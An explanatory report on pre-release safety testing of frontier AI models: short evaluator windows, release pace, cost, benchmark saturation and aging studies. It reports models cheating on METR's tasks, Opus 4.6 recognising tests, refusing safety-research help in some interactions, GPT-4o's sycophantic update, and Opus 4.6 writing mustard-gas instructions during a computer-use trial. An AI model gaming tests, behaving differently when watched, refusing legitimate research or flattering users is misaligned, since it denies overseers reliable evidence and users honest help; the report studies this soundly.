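The testing window, the time outside evaluators have with a leading model before its release, is often about a week. One team had three working days to test Claude Opus 4.6. At 30 seconds a clip, each expert who rated videos for Jiang and colleagues would have needed about 34 working days, and outside evaluators rarely have that long.

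### A new model about once a month

The pace of releases depends on what counts as a new model. In mid-2026 OpenAI introduced GPT-5.6 as a family of three: Sol, its most capable model; Terra, a cheaper one; and Luna, the fastest. In August it updated Sol and Luna. That is five releases in one summer if every version counts, or one if only major models do.

*The Release Clock* (Segreto, 2026) counts the main text and reasoning models of seven developers, treating a family launched on the same day as one release. The table shows the average number of days between releases.

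| | 2024 | 2025 | 2026, to mid-July |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 116 | 55 | 29 |
| OpenAI | 103 | 52 | 35 |
| All seven developers together | 29 | 14 | 8 |

The combined figure fell partly because more companies started releasing models, so the rows for single developers are a better guide to how soon a model gets a successor. Even in those rows, Segreto attributes some of the change to small updates that developers would once have saved for a major version. The count excludes image and video models.

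Developers' own documents show a similar pace. Anthropic's system card for Claude Sonnet 5 is dated 30 June 2026, and its system card for Claude Opus 5 is dated 24 July, just over three weeks later. Anthropic states that Sonnet 5 did not advance its capability frontier and that Opus 5 was no more capable overall than Claude Fable 5, which was already on sale.

Averages are a poor basis for planning, though. By Segreto's count, Google's average gap between releases had widened in the first half of 2026. Then, according to Artificial Analysis, Google DeepMind released four models in seven weeks, ending with Gemini 4 Neon on 18 November. At least one of the four was more than a minor variant, as Gemini 4 Carbon scored nine points higher than its predecessor on Artificial Analysis's index.

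### Three days to three weeks

Developers often report that outsiders tested a model but not how long the tests took. Michael Chen (miclchen) gathered the publicly available durations in *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*. He compiled the list with the help of an AI model and advises readers to check the original sources. The figures for o3 and GPT-5 in the table below are the ones he quotes. The rest come from the developers' or evaluators' own documents unless the table names a news report.

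Three evaluators appear in the table. METR is a nonprofit that measures how well models work on their own, mostly on software tasks. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) is a government body, and SecureBio is a nonprofit that studies biological risks.

Exact figures for evaluation time are scarce for models released since May 2026. METR (2026) describes its access to GPT-5.6 Sol but does not say how long it lasted. Ticong (2026), in *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*, reports that Anthropic declined to let UK AISI test Claude Mythos 5.1 before its release. The claim comes from unnamed people who spoke to the Financial Times.

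| Model | Release | Evaluator | Documented time | Weekdays, roughly | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | METR | 7 days | 5 | OpenAI |
| o3 and o4-mini | April 2025 | METR | 15 days, or three weeks | 11 to 15 | Chen |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | METR | Three weeks | 15 | Chen |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | November 2025 | METR | Two weeks | 10 | METR |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | UK AISI | 8 days | 6 | Anthropic |
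| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | UK AISI | 3 working days | 3 | Anthropic |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | SecureBio | 2 to 9 April | 6 | OpenAI |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Mid-2026 | METR | Not stated | Unknown | METR |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | By September 2026 | UK AISI | No access before release | 0 | Ticong |

The two figures for o3 come from OpenAI's system card (15 days) and METR's report (three weeks). They agree if OpenAI was counting working days.

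In *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (Axios, July 2026), some testers said they were getting far less time than before, in some cases days instead of weeks. The documented figures neither confirm nor refute this. METR had six days with o1-preview in September 2024, according to Chen, so very short windows are not new. METR's windows got longer during 2025, before the figures stop. UK AISI's time with Anthropic's models fell from eight days to three working days, but two releases are too few to show a trend.

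The table may also be unrepresentative, because it includes only cases where someone published a duration. And evaluators who get access a week before release may not spend the whole week testing.

### What fills two weeks

METR published a dated log of its work on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, an OpenAI model for programming. Its main measure was the model's time horizon. METR takes software tasks, estimates how long each would take a skilled person, and finds the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. If $t$ is the time a person needs and $h$ is the time horizon, the fitted curve has the form

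$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{\beta}}$$

where $\beta$ sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. For a task of length $h$, the probability is one half.

Getting access to the model took up much of the time. METR reports that it received an early checkpoint on 4 November 2025, a version with readable reasoning on 5 November and a newer checkpoint on 7 November. On 11 November OpenAI told METR that the newer checkpoint was the final one. The next day, OpenAI warned that a bug might have affected that checkpoint and said METR should ideally rerun its tests. METR collected nearly all the results in its report after that warning. It sent OpenAI a preliminary version on 14 November and published the report on 19 November, so the main measurements took a week at most.

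Evaluators also have to get the model to perform at its best, which they call elicitation. A low score can mean that the model lacks an ability or that the software connecting it to the task suits it badly. METR tried Codex, OpenAI's own software for the model, which seemed to do worse than METR's, but METR could not complete an exact comparison during the assessment. Other evaluations had even less time for elicitation. METR ran what OpenAI (2025) calls "quick experiments" on GPT-4.5, using software tuned for an older model, o1. TechCrunch's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time to test* reported that METR, after testing o3, expected more elicitation to produce higher scores.

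Running the tests is the part of an evaluation that is mostly automated. METR's suite for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max had 170 tasks, and each attempt could use up to 32 million tokens, the highest limit METR had set.

Scoring also needs people. An AI monitor checked 385 attempts and flagged 27 in which the model might have cheated, for example by exploiting a flaw in the test. METR's staff read all 27 and confirmed 14. Marking those 14 as failures lowered the estimated time horizon from about 3 hours 48 minutes to about 2 hours 45 minutes. The staff also read failed attempts and found seven faulty tasks. Excluding those tasks raised the estimate to 3 hours 28 minutes. Skipping this reading to save time would have noticeably changed the published estimate.

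Sometimes such checks leave no usable number. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same software. Counting the cheating as failure gave a time horizon of about 11 hours, and counting it as success gave more than 270 hours. Discarding those attempts gave 71 hours, but it left several of the longest tasks without data, so the 95% confidence interval ran from 13 to 11,400 hours. METR did not consider any of these estimates robust and relied partly on OpenAI's other test scores and on the long-term trend. More time would probably have helped only if METR had used it to write tasks that were harder to cheat on.

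The last stage is writing and review. Under METR's agreement with OpenAI, the company's communications and legal staff had to approve the report before publication. METR says the review did not change its conclusions or tone, but METR had to fit the review in before the release.

### Why Apollo Research gave no verdict on Claude Opus 4.6

Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception and other signs of misaligned goals, received an early checkpoint of Opus 4.6 on 24 January 2026 and another on 26 January. Anthropic released the model on 5 February. In preliminary tests Apollo saw no extreme misbehaviour, but the model's outputs often included remarks that it was probably being tested.

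Such remarks weaken the evidence from good behaviour, because a model that recognises a test may behave differently elsewhere. Apollo concluded that it could learn little more without substantial new experiments, which would take significant time to develop, so it gave no formal assessment. In its summary in Anthropic's system card, Apollo states that its testing should not count as evidence for or against the model's alignment.

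UK AISI did reach conclusions about the same model, Opus 4.6, in three working days. It found no cases in which the model sabotaged AI safety research, and found that the model refused to help with such research in 26% of interactions, compared with 60% for Opus 4.5. UK AISI had tested Opus 4.5 for the same kind of sabotage in November, with software it had already built, so it could largely repeat an existing test, whereas Apollo would have had to design a new one.

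Opus 4.6 often mentioned being evaluated in Apollo's tests but did so in only 2.3% of UK AISI's interactions, perhaps because the two teams used different scenarios. A model that rarely mentions a test may still recognise one. When UK AISI showed Opus 4.6 two conversations and asked which was an evaluation, it was right 80% of the time. UK AISI listed this ability as a limitation of its results.

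A decision like Apollo's is sometimes better than a rushed verdict, because readers could have mistaken a few days without alarming results for evidence that the model was safe. The decision didn't delay the release. Anthropic relied on its own tests, which included about 2,400 automated investigations of the model's behaviour, and on UK AISI's findings. The case also doesn't show how many days would have been enough, since nobody yet has a reliable way to test a model that can tell it is being tested.

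### Twenty business days

Two documents from 2025 recommend at least 20 business days, both with conditions. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which developers can sign to help show that they comply with the AI Act, describes this as "appropriate for most systemic risks and model evaluation methods" (Appendix 3.4, as quoted by Chen). AEF-1, a standard for evaluations, describes it as "often necessary" for the various stages of an evaluation "when assessing substantially novel systems".

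None of the documented evaluations in the table lasted the recommended twenty business days, or four weeks. METR came closest with GPT-5. It received its first checkpoint four weeks before the release, but its work took three weeks. UK AISI had less than a sixth of the recommended time with Opus 4.6.

These shortfalls do not necessarily violate the Code. GPT-4.5 and o3 came out before it existed. The words "most" and "often" allow exceptions, and a developer could argue that an update such as Opus 4.6 is not substantially novel. A developer's own team may also have tested a model for 20 business days even if outsiders had only three.

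The recommendation is hard to combine with the current pace. Four weeks is 28 days, almost exactly the average gap between Anthropic's main releases in the first half of 2026. A team that gave each of those models the full time would finish one just as the next came out, with no time left for any other developer. In general, the average number of evaluations in progress equals the rate at which models arrive multiplied by the time each one takes. With a new main model every 8 days from the seven developers together, that is

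$$\frac{1}{8} \times 28 = 3.5$$

so an organisation that wanted to test them all would need to run three or four full evaluations at any given moment. METR can't test every model. On its page *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, it warns that limited capacity may delay its measurements or make it skip some releases. Its list of evaluation reports, in *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control*, has nine from 2025 and two from 2026. METR has also taken on wider studies of risks inside AI companies, so lack of time is not the only likely reason for the drop.

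### Shared connections and expensive tests

Evaluators can do less testing in the same amount of time if they can use the model only slowly. Axios reports that researchers often get a single connection to the model, with a usage cap, and have to share it with other testers. They soon reach the cap and cannot run large tests before release.

If all 385 of the attempts METR checked for cheating had used the full 32 million tokens each, they would have needed about 12.3 billion tokens. At a hypothetical limit of one million tokens a minute, the run would take about 8.6 days, or almost 26 if three testers shared the connection equally. Real attempts often end early, so these are upper limits, but a single run could still fill a one-week window before anyone started scoring.

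Results also depend on the limit set for each attempt. UK AISI allowed GPT-5.5 up to 50 million tokens per attempt on short cybersecurity tasks and 100 million on simulated networks. OpenAI reports that the model's performance was still improving at both limits, so the scores probably understate what an attacker using more tokens could do. In one of ten attempts, GPT-5.5 completed a simulated attack on a company network that would take an expert about 20 hours. With only ten attempts, the 95% confidence interval for the success rate runs from below 1% to about 45%. Narrowing that range would take many more long runs.

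The cost of testing is rising mainly because the tests are getting longer and harder. A newer model can be cheaper to test on the same task. Irregular, a security company, found that each success on its long cyberattack scenarios cost 2.7 times as much with GPT-5.4 as with GPT-5.5. But evaluators need harder tasks once models solve the old ones. Chris Canal, who runs the evaluation company EquiStamp, told Axios that a responsible version of one such test would require buying details of unknown software flaws, at $50,000 to $100,000 each.

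Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, says short windows, restricted connections and costly tests all arise because companies give access voluntarily and evaluators have to stay on good terms with them. Anthropic's decision about Mythos 5.1 fits this explanation, since UK AISI could apparently do nothing about it before the release. The explanation works less well for rising costs, because harder tests would be expensive even with guaranteed access.

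### Testing during training

Developers can reply that only a small part of their testing happens in the last few days before a release. OpenAI ran automated tests for dangerous abilities throughout the training of GPT-4.5 and again on the version it launched. Anthropic tested several snapshots of Opus 4.5 during training and used the highest score any of them reached. Its studies with expert red teamers and with people attempting biology tasks needed more time, so they used an earlier snapshot. Anthropic then compared automated test scores to check that this snapshot performed as well as the released model.

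The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, also argues in *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025) that different models need different amounts of testing. It says that comparing a new model with earlier ones on automated benchmarks takes days and is often enough for small improvements. A model close to a danger threshold needs a deeper assessment, which takes from a few days to a couple of weeks, or longer if it turns up something unexpected. Some developers add precautionary safeguards and continue testing during a limited release. OpenAI did something similar with GPT-5.6, releasing it first as a preview while testing continued.

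This answer is reasonable for many releases, because it makes little sense to spend four weeks on every cheaper variant of a model that has already been fully assessed. Developers can also make a short window more useful by sharing internal results. OpenAI gave METR some of its own scores for GPT-4.5 and helped interpret them, which made METR's findings more robust.

A model's behaviour can change a lot even when its abilities improve only slightly. Opus 4.6 refused to help with safety research less than half as often as Opus 4.5. Anthropic rated the alignment risk of Sonnet 5 as very low but higher than that of earlier Sonnet models, even though Sonnet 5 did not advance the company's capability frontier. Developers who use only benchmark scores to decide how much testing a model needs could miss such changes.

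Developers' own teams also run short of time. Anthropic disclosed that, under time pressure, its staff had used Opus 4.6 to debug the software for testing that same model, analyse results and fix problems. The company considered the risk small because it had found no sign of dangerous goals in the model. It also warned that teams on tight schedules may accept code changes they don't fully understand.

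Some evaluators would prefer to start earlier. Marius Hobbhahn, who heads Apollo Research, argues that a misaligned model could cause harm during training or internal testing, so the public release is no longer the most important time to check it. If he is right, even a four-week window just before release would come too late for some risks.

### Did any window cover images, sound or video?

The descriptions of the windows in the table mention no tests aimed at images, sound or video. METR used software tasks, and UK AISI looked for sabotage of research. SecureBio tested GPT-5.5 with biology questions, longer tasks and open-ended conversations. Some of its questions may have included pictures, as certain virology tests do, but OpenAI's summary gives no separate result for them.

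Outside testing of an older model, GPT-4o, probably did include speech and images, because the model works with both. Chen quotes OpenAI as saying that outside red teamers had access to versions of GPT-4o from early March to late June 2024, starting about two and a half months before the launch. But OpenAI did not state how long each person had, so this period cannot be compared with METR's seven days or UK AISI's eight.

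Developers do run their own tests with images, and the results can differ from those for text. In OpenAI's standard text test, GPT-4.5 answered 71% of harmless requests that touched on sensitive subjects and refused the rest. In the test that combined text and images, it answered only 31%. o1 answered 79% and 96%, so the gap between the two models was much larger with images. The two tests used different requests, so the images may not be the only reason for the difference.

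Testing a model on images can also take longer than asking it a set of single questions. For example, OpenAI built o3 to crop and transform pictures while it reasons, so an evaluator may have to follow a series of steps to find where an answer went wrong.

The most worrying result comes from a small trial by Anthropic. Its main automated investigations of Opus 4.6 used text, but in this trial the model could also operate a computer through its graphical interface, with programs such as a spreadsheet. Anthropic found kinds of misuse that were absent or much rarer in text-only conversations. In one case, Opus 4.6 filled a spreadsheet with detailed instructions for making mustard gas. Anthropic concluded that its usual training was probably less effective in this setting. Opus 4.5 gave similar results in the same trial, so it probably already had this weakness in November, when UK AISI spent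 eight days testing it for something else.

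## When does an evaluation lose its purpose?

An evaluation is obsolete when its result can no longer inform the decision it was meant for. Its age alone doesn't determine this. A two-year-old test of the bus stop assistant is still useful if the bus company is deciding whether to keep the version that was tested. A test from last week is useless for choosing a supplier if the company has already signed the contract.

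One way to check whether an evaluation still has a purpose is to ask whether the opposite result would now change anyone's choice. It might not if people use a different model from the one tested, someone has already made the decision, the test no longer distinguishes between models, or the conditions of the study have changed.

### A different model from the one tested

METR spent seven days testing an earlier checkpoint of GPT-4.5 than the one OpenAI released in February 2025. It estimated a time horizon of about 30 minutes, and its results seemed consistent with OpenAI's scores, which put the model between GPT-4o and o1. OpenAI's *GPT-4.5 System Card* (2025) warns that results for the version in use may vary slightly with system updates, final parameters and the system prompt. Without a comparison of the two checkpoints, readers cannot tell how well the 30-minute estimate applies to the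 released model.

This evaluation was probably not obsolete when it ended. A time horizon of several hours would have been a reason to check again before the release. OpenAI also ran a final round of automated tests on the launched model, so the company did not rely only on results from the earlier checkpoint.

The difference between versions can be much larger. In December 2024 ARC Prize, a nonprofit that tests abstract reasoning, gave its ARC-AGI-1 puzzles to a preview of OpenAI's o3. The preview scored 76% with limited computing power and 88% with much more. ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025) reports that the o3 OpenAI released the following April scored 41% at the low reasoning setting and 53% at the medium one.

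OpenAI confirmed that the released o3 was a different model from the preview, which had handled only text. The released model also accepted images, used less computing power per question and had extra training for chat. OpenAI had not trained it directly on the ARC-AGI-1 data, although it had used 75% of that data to train the preview. Because these changes came together, nobody can say how much adding images contributed to the difference in scores. The settings don't match exactly either, because at the high reasoning setting the released model answered only 37 of 100 puzzles, too few for a fair score. ARC Prize added a notice to its original post, *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub*, that the released version was not the one it had tested.

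Evaluators can avoid the mismatch by waiting for the final checkpoint, which METR received for GPT-5.6 Sol. But the final checkpoint is often ready only shortly before release, so evaluators who wait for it are more likely to finish late.

### Six weeks after the launch

According to Chen, OpenAI launched GPT-4o on 13 May 2024, about six weeks before its outside red teamers finished. Nothing they found in those weeks could affect the decision to launch. METR's report on GPT-4o is dated 7 August.

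However, OpenAI had more than one decision to make about GPT-4o. The *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) describes four phases of red teaming with more than 100 people in total. In the first phase, ten testers used a checkpoint that could take in and produce both text and sound. The second phase added images as input, and the third added them as output. In the fourth, testers spoke to near-final versions through the iPhone app and could also show them video.

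When OpenAI published the card in August, its new voice mode was available only in a limited trial, and red teaming of the version for outside developers was still under way. During testing, OpenAI had noticed that the model occasionally imitated the user's own voice without being asked. It restricted the model to preset voices and built a classifier to cut off any other voice. A finding like this could still protect most future users of the voice mode, even if it came too late for the May launch. Evaluators of a multimodal model therefore need to know when each modality is released, since a test that comes after the text release can still come before the speech release.

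### When every leading model scores 90%

A timely test of the right model can also fail to help anyone choose between models. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) calls a benchmark saturated when the best models' scores are too close to separate statistically and near the highest score the test seems to allow. If the scores are close together but well below that maximum, it calls the benchmark stagnated, because a new kind of model may still spread the scores out again.

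They measured how tightly the top scores cluster on 60 text benchmarks. Let $s_1$ be the best score, $s_k$ the score of the model in place $k$ (normally fifth), and $n$ the number of questions. The index $S$ compares the gap between the two scores with its estimated standard error:

$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{s_1(1-s_1) + s_k(1-s_k)}{\sqrt{n}}}, \qquad S = \exp\!\left[-\left(\frac{s_1 - s_k}{\text{SE}}\right)^2\right]$$

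$S$ is 1 if the two models tie and approaches 0 as the gap grows. Of the 60 benchmarks, 29 had an index of at least 0.7, which Akhtar and colleagues count as high, and 14 of those reached 0.9.

MMMU-Pro is a clear case of a multimodal test losing its purpose. On Vals AI's *MMMU Pro* page, the top three scores on 1 September 2026 were 90.64%, 89.88% and 89.31%, all from Claude models. Vals AI considers the test saturated, so it has archived it and no longer runs it on new models. Artificial Analysis' *MMMU-Pro Benchmark* page includes later releases, and the scores there are also close together, with GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Carbon at 89% and Gemini 4 Argon at 88%.

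The first and third Vals AI scores, with the Stanford team's count of 1,730 questions in MMMU-Pro, give a standard error of 6.6 percentage points and an index of 0.96. The formula divides by the square root of $n$ instead of $n$, as if the test had only about 42 questions. Akhtar and colleagues did this so that a few very large benchmarks would not dominate their results. Dividing by the full 1,730 gives a standard error of 1.0 percentage points and an index of 0.18, which counts as low.

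The count of 29 therefore depends heavily on one choice in the formula. When Akhtar and colleagues used the full number of questions, only 18% of the benchmarks stayed in the same category out of five, although their order by saturation changed little. For MMMU-Pro, the practical conclusion is the same either way, because even with all 1,730 questions counted, the 1.3-point gap between first and third place is smaller than the 2.0 points that chance could easily produce. A paired comparison, question by question, might separate the models better.

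The same formula weakens the study's recommendation to write larger tests. Larger tests had lower indices, but a larger $n$ lowers the index automatically. Age had a modest effect. 43% of benchmarks under two years old were saturated, compared with 55% of those over five, but the difference was not statistically significant. Secret test questions did not seem to help, though only four of the 60 benchmarks had them.

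Models get close to the maximum score on some new tests very quickly. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 98% on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of very hard mathematics problems, and 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a successor to the puzzles that o3 had struggled with. Nearly half of the image-test questions that Yuan and colleagues audited already had average scores above 90%.

Whether a saturated test is obsolete depends on the decision it informs. A university that wants the best model for questions about diagrams learns almost nothing from scores of 90.6% and 89.3%. If it only wants to know whether any model can handle such questions, scores near 90% are useful, provided that they reflect real ability. Akhtar and colleagues count mastery of a well-designed test as progress. Amin Karbasi, chief AI scientist at Cisco, suggested to Axios that high scores may instead come from companies training on the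 benchmarks.

Answers to old tests may also contain information that the scores leave out. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) describes an experiment in which judge models read only correct solutions to easy questions. By comparing two models' solutions at a time, the judges estimated how well 16 newer models would do on harder questions. The squared error of these estimates was about a fifth of the error from assuming that every new model had the average ability of earlier ones.

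But the method is least reliable when evaluators need it most. In science and maths it did no better than that simple average in four of ten half-year periods, and judges from late 2024 underestimated the first reasoning models of early 2025. Hiding the models' reasoning also made the error three to four times as large in science, coding and cybersecurity, and many commercial developers hide it.

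### Nobody wants to work without AI

The last kind of obsolescence affects studies with people. In early 2025, METR ran an experiment in which experienced programmers took 19% longer on their tasks when they could use AI (95% confidence interval 2% to 39%). A company could have taken this as a reason not to buy AI tools. By August the tools had changed, so METR started a new experiment with ten of the original programmers and 47 others.

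METR (2026) used the same basic design. Programmers listed the tasks they planned to do, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI for each task. But more programmers refused to take part this time because they did not want to work without AI. Among those who did take part, 30% to 50% said they had held back some tasks for the same reason. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably discouraged more people from taking part.

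Holding back tasks can hide the effect of AI completely. Suppose a programmer has ten tasks that each take ten hours without AI, and AI shortens three of them to two hours but doesn't speed up the other seven. Using AI on everything would reduce the total from 100 hours to 76, a saving of 24%. If the programmer submits only the other seven tasks, the experiment will show no saving.

In METR's data, tasks took the returning programmers an estimated 18% less time with AI (interval from 38% less to 9% more) and the new programmers an estimated 4% less (interval from 15% less to 9% more). METR considers these figures unreliable and thinks the real speed-up is probably larger. Some programmers also ran several AI agents at once, which made it hard to record how long each task took.

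METR is considering other designs, each with its own weakness. Assigning each programmer to work either with or without AI for the whole study would make programmers less selective about which tasks they submit, but even more people might refuse to join. Fixed tasks would prevent programmers from holding any back, but would be less realistic than letting them do their own work. Surveys are easier to run, but their results may be inflated. In one that METR (2026) published in May, respondents estimated that AI had made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025 and twice as valuable in March 2026, and METR saw some reasons to think these estimates were too high.

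None of this undermines the first experiment's result for early 2025, but that result is of little use to a company buying AI tools in 2026, and METR could not update it by repeating the same procedure. A study comparing travellers with and without a voice assistant would have the same problem once few people agreed to travel without one.

### How long does a result stay current?

A simple model shows how quickly releases can overtake an evaluation. It is only an illustration, with an assumed average of 60 days between a model and its successor. Suppose first that successors arrive at random, with about a 1 in 60 chance of a release on any given day. The chance of getting through one day without a release is then about $59/60$, and the chance of getting through $T$ days is about $(59/60)^T$, or more exactly

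$$P(\text{still the latest after } T \text{ days}) = e^{-T/60}$$

If a successor instead arrives exactly every 60 days, an evaluation that starts on launch day and takes $T$ days has $60 - T$ days of use before the next release, or none if $T \geq 60$. In the table, the average for random releases counts an evaluation as having zero days left if a successor arrives before it finishes.

| Length of the evaluation | Random releases: chance the model is still the latest | Random releases: average days of use left | Regular releases: days of use left |
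|---|---|---|---|
| 7 days | 89% | 53 | 53 |
| 15 days | 78% | 47 | 45 |
| 28 days | 63% | 38 | 32 |
| 60 days | 37% | 22 | 0 |
| 180 days | 5% | 3 | 0 |

The release pattern makes little difference to evaluations that take a week or two. A study of 60 days or more can produce a current result only if the successor is late. The pattern also affects when to begin. With regular releases, starting 30 days after the launch uses half the available time, whereas with random releases the chance in the second column is the same on any starting day.

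Real gaps can be shorter than 60 days. Segreto found an average of 29 days for Anthropic in the first half of 2026, which lowers the chance to 60% for a 15-day evaluation and 38% for a 28-day one. Real releases also tend to come in bursts, which neither version of the model accounts for.

Testing more combinations of modalities makes $T$ longer. Suppose an evaluator of a video generator needs five days to set up, plus a day and a half for each combination of inputs. That is roughly how long one expert would need to rate 1,000 clips, with weekends included. A model with $k$ input modalities has $2^k - 1$ combinations, so

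$$T = 5 + 1.5\,(2^k - 1)$$

The evaluation takes 6.5 days for a generator that accepts only text, 9.5 days with images added, 15.5 with sound as well and 27.5 with all four modalities. If successors arrive at random every 60 days on average, the chance of finishing while the model is still the latest drops from 90% with text alone to 63% with all four. Covering all 225 pairings of inputs and outputs at the same speed would take almost a year, and the chance would fall to about 0.3%.

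Evaluators can shorten some of this by working in parallel. Yuan and colleagues needed 775 hours of graphics-processor time to run one medium-sized model on 18 image tests. That takes 32 days on one processor and about four days on eight. Finding eight times as many trained raters at short notice is harder than adding processors. Evaluators can also skip some combinations, but they may miss harm that only those combinations would reveal.

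### Old models, trends and recalls

The timing model assumes that an evaluation stops being useful when a successor is released, which is too strict when people keep using the old model. OpenAI was still updating GPT-4o in April 2025, almost a year after its launch, and OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* reports that 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week at the time. An evaluation of GPT-4o could have mattered to many of them, whatever else OpenAI had released since.

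According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company had made five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness without changing the model's name. A test from May 2024 might therefore no longer have described the model people were using. Downloaded weights, such as a copy of Gemma 4, stay the same until their owner replaces them. An old evaluation of that copy can remain useful for years if the owner also keeps the settings and surrounding software the same.

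Results can also help people judge newer models, even when it is too late for them to inform the release of the model tested. For example, METR relied partly on the long-term trend when it concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol could not fully automate AI research. The checkpoint mismatch with GPT-4.5 hardly matters for that trend. METR's estimates rose from about 30 minutes for GPT-4.5 to about 2 hours 45 minutes for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max nine months later, so an error of a few minutes in the first figure would barely change the slope.

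Trends can break, however. The best score on ARC-AGI-1 rose from 0% with GPT-3 in 2020 to only 5% with GPT-4o in 2024, and then o3-preview reached 76%. Anyone extrapolating from the earlier scores would have expected years of slow progress. The judges from late 2024 failed at about the same time, when models that reason at length before answering arrived.

A finding that arrives after release is the hardest case to judge, because the developer can sometimes reverse the release. OpenAI finished rolling out an update to GPT-4o on Friday 25 April 2025. Automated tests had mostly looked good, and a small group of users had liked the new version. Some expert testers felt the behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy, the tendency to flatter users and agree with them. By Sunday the update's sycophancy was clear, and on Monday OpenAI began returning users to the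 previous version, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI initially thought that several changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone, may have caused the problem together. Testing changes separately can miss such combined effects, just as testing modules separately can. The rollback also restored the older version, so evaluations that were out of date on Friday applied again by Tuesday.

Something similar happened with ByteDance's Seedance 2.0, which generates video and sound together. It entered open testing on a Saturday in February 2026. Sixth Tone's *Viral Deepfake Demo Prompts ByteDance to Limit New AI Video Tool* describes how, two days later, the well-known video creator Pan Tianhong showed that it could recreate his voice from a single photo. TechNode (2026) reports that he had supplied no recording. Pan's voice is easy to find online, so the model may have learnt it in training,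 and a private person's photo might not have had the same effect. ByteDance stopped accepting realistic photos and videos of people as references the day Pan showed this. It also began requiring users to record their own face and voice before creating a digital avatar of themselves.

Both findings came too late to inform the decision whether to release the model, but in time to inform a decision whether to withdraw or restrict it. A company that runs a model on its own servers can withdraw or restrict it at any time, so the red teamers who worked on GPT-4o after its launch could still have given OpenAI a reason to change or withdraw it. A developer that releases downloadable weights can publish a corrected version and warn people, but it cannot take back the copies they already have.

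## How old are the models in published studies when the studies appear?

A study from Oxford University found that people who asked AI models about their health often got wrong advice, mostly because of how they phrased their questions. Kevin Roose, a technology columnist at the New York Times, objected that the participants had used only GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Command R+, according to Axios' *AI is advancing too quickly for research to keep up* (2026). When the Axios article appeared in February 2026, GPT-4o was 21 months old and ChatGPT had switched to GPT-5.2.

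Model age is the time between a model's release and the publication of a study that tested it. In 2026 several researchers measured it across thousands of studies and found that a model age of 21 months was a little high but not unusual.

### From eight months to seventeen

In *When Technology Outruns Science*, Gabashvili (2026) examined 1,845 publications from between 2023 and 28 November 2026 that compare language models with one another or with another standard, such as human performance. If a study tested several models, Gabashvili used the newest one, so the other models were often older than the figures suggest. A preprint and a journal article about the same study count as two publications. Gabashvili also checked whether the developer had released a successor before the publication date.

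| Year | Publications | Median model age | Age exceeded by the oldest tenth | Published after a successor's release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 190 | 246 days | 365 days | 68.9% |
| 2024 | 497 | 482 days | 654 days | 90.4% |
| 2025 | 426 | 557 days | 996 days | 91.9% |
| 2026, to 28 November | 732 | 531 days | 1,295 days | 97.0% |

The last column leaves out the few publications for which Gabashvili could not identify a successor. Its figures kept rising in 2026 even though the median age fell slightly. This is expected when developers release models more often, because a delay of the same length then spans more releases. The oldest models also got older, and in 2026 one publication in ten tested only models that were at least about three and a half years old.

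Part of the rise before 2025 was unavoidable, because ChatGPT came out in late 2022 and a 2023 study of it could not involve a model much more than a year old. Gabashvili's sources also changed, which makes early and late years harder to compare. Existing literature reviews supplied 177 of the 190 publications from 2023 but only 8 of the 732 from 2026. The comparison between 2025 and 2026 is safer. Among the publications Gabashvili found by searching directly, the median model age was 537 days in 2025 and 523 in 2026.

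Gabashvili cites Kim, Landman and Sundaram (2026), who examined 5,343 medical publications and found a median model age of 14.2 months. Newer releases were available for 94% of the papers. The 1,426 health-related publications in Gabashvili's own collection have the same median, but the two collections may share many papers, which would make the match weaker confirmation.

Some users switch models much faster than researchers do. Cawley (2026), in *Teams are moving to new models almost as fast as labs release*, reports that most AI traffic runs on models less than two months old, according to data from Vercel, a cloud company for web developers. This figure is a poor guide to what patients and doctors use, because hospitals can't change models by editing one setting, as web developers often can.

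### A literature that never changes its models

Bin Tareaf, Al-Rajab and Loucif (2026), in *The widening evaluation gap in medical large language model research*, searched PubMed, an index of medical research, for reports on generative language models from January 2023 to June 2026. They kept 11,628 records, including reviews and commentaries. A program looked for model names in the titles and abstracts and found a datable one in about half of the records. For these 5,775, the researchers calculated the evaluation lag in quarters of a year:

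$$\text{lag} = \text{quarter of publication} - \text{quarter of the newest release in the named family}$$

A family here is a line of models such as GPT-4, which includes GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1. Because abstracts often give only the family, the program treated each study as having used the newest version in that family available when the study appeared. If an abstract named several families, the program used the one with the newest release.

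The mean lag grew from 1.33 quarters (four months) in early 2023 to 6.08 quarters (18 months) in spring 2026. Some of this growth would have occurred even if researchers had kept the same habits, because a family that gets no more releases ages by one quarter every quarter. If half of all studies test such a family and half test one that gets a new version every quarter, the lag stays constant for the second family and the mean grows by half a quarter each quarter. The mean grows more slowly if researchers move from the first family to the second.

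Bin Tareaf and colleagues therefore compared the real literature with an imaginary one in which each family keeps the share of studies it had in 2023. The mean lag in the imaginary literature grows by 0.753 quarters per quarter and reaches 10.92 quarters by spring 2026. In the real one it grew by 0.329. The share of the growth that researchers avoided by moving to newer families is

$$1 - \frac{0.329}{0.753} \approx 56\%$$

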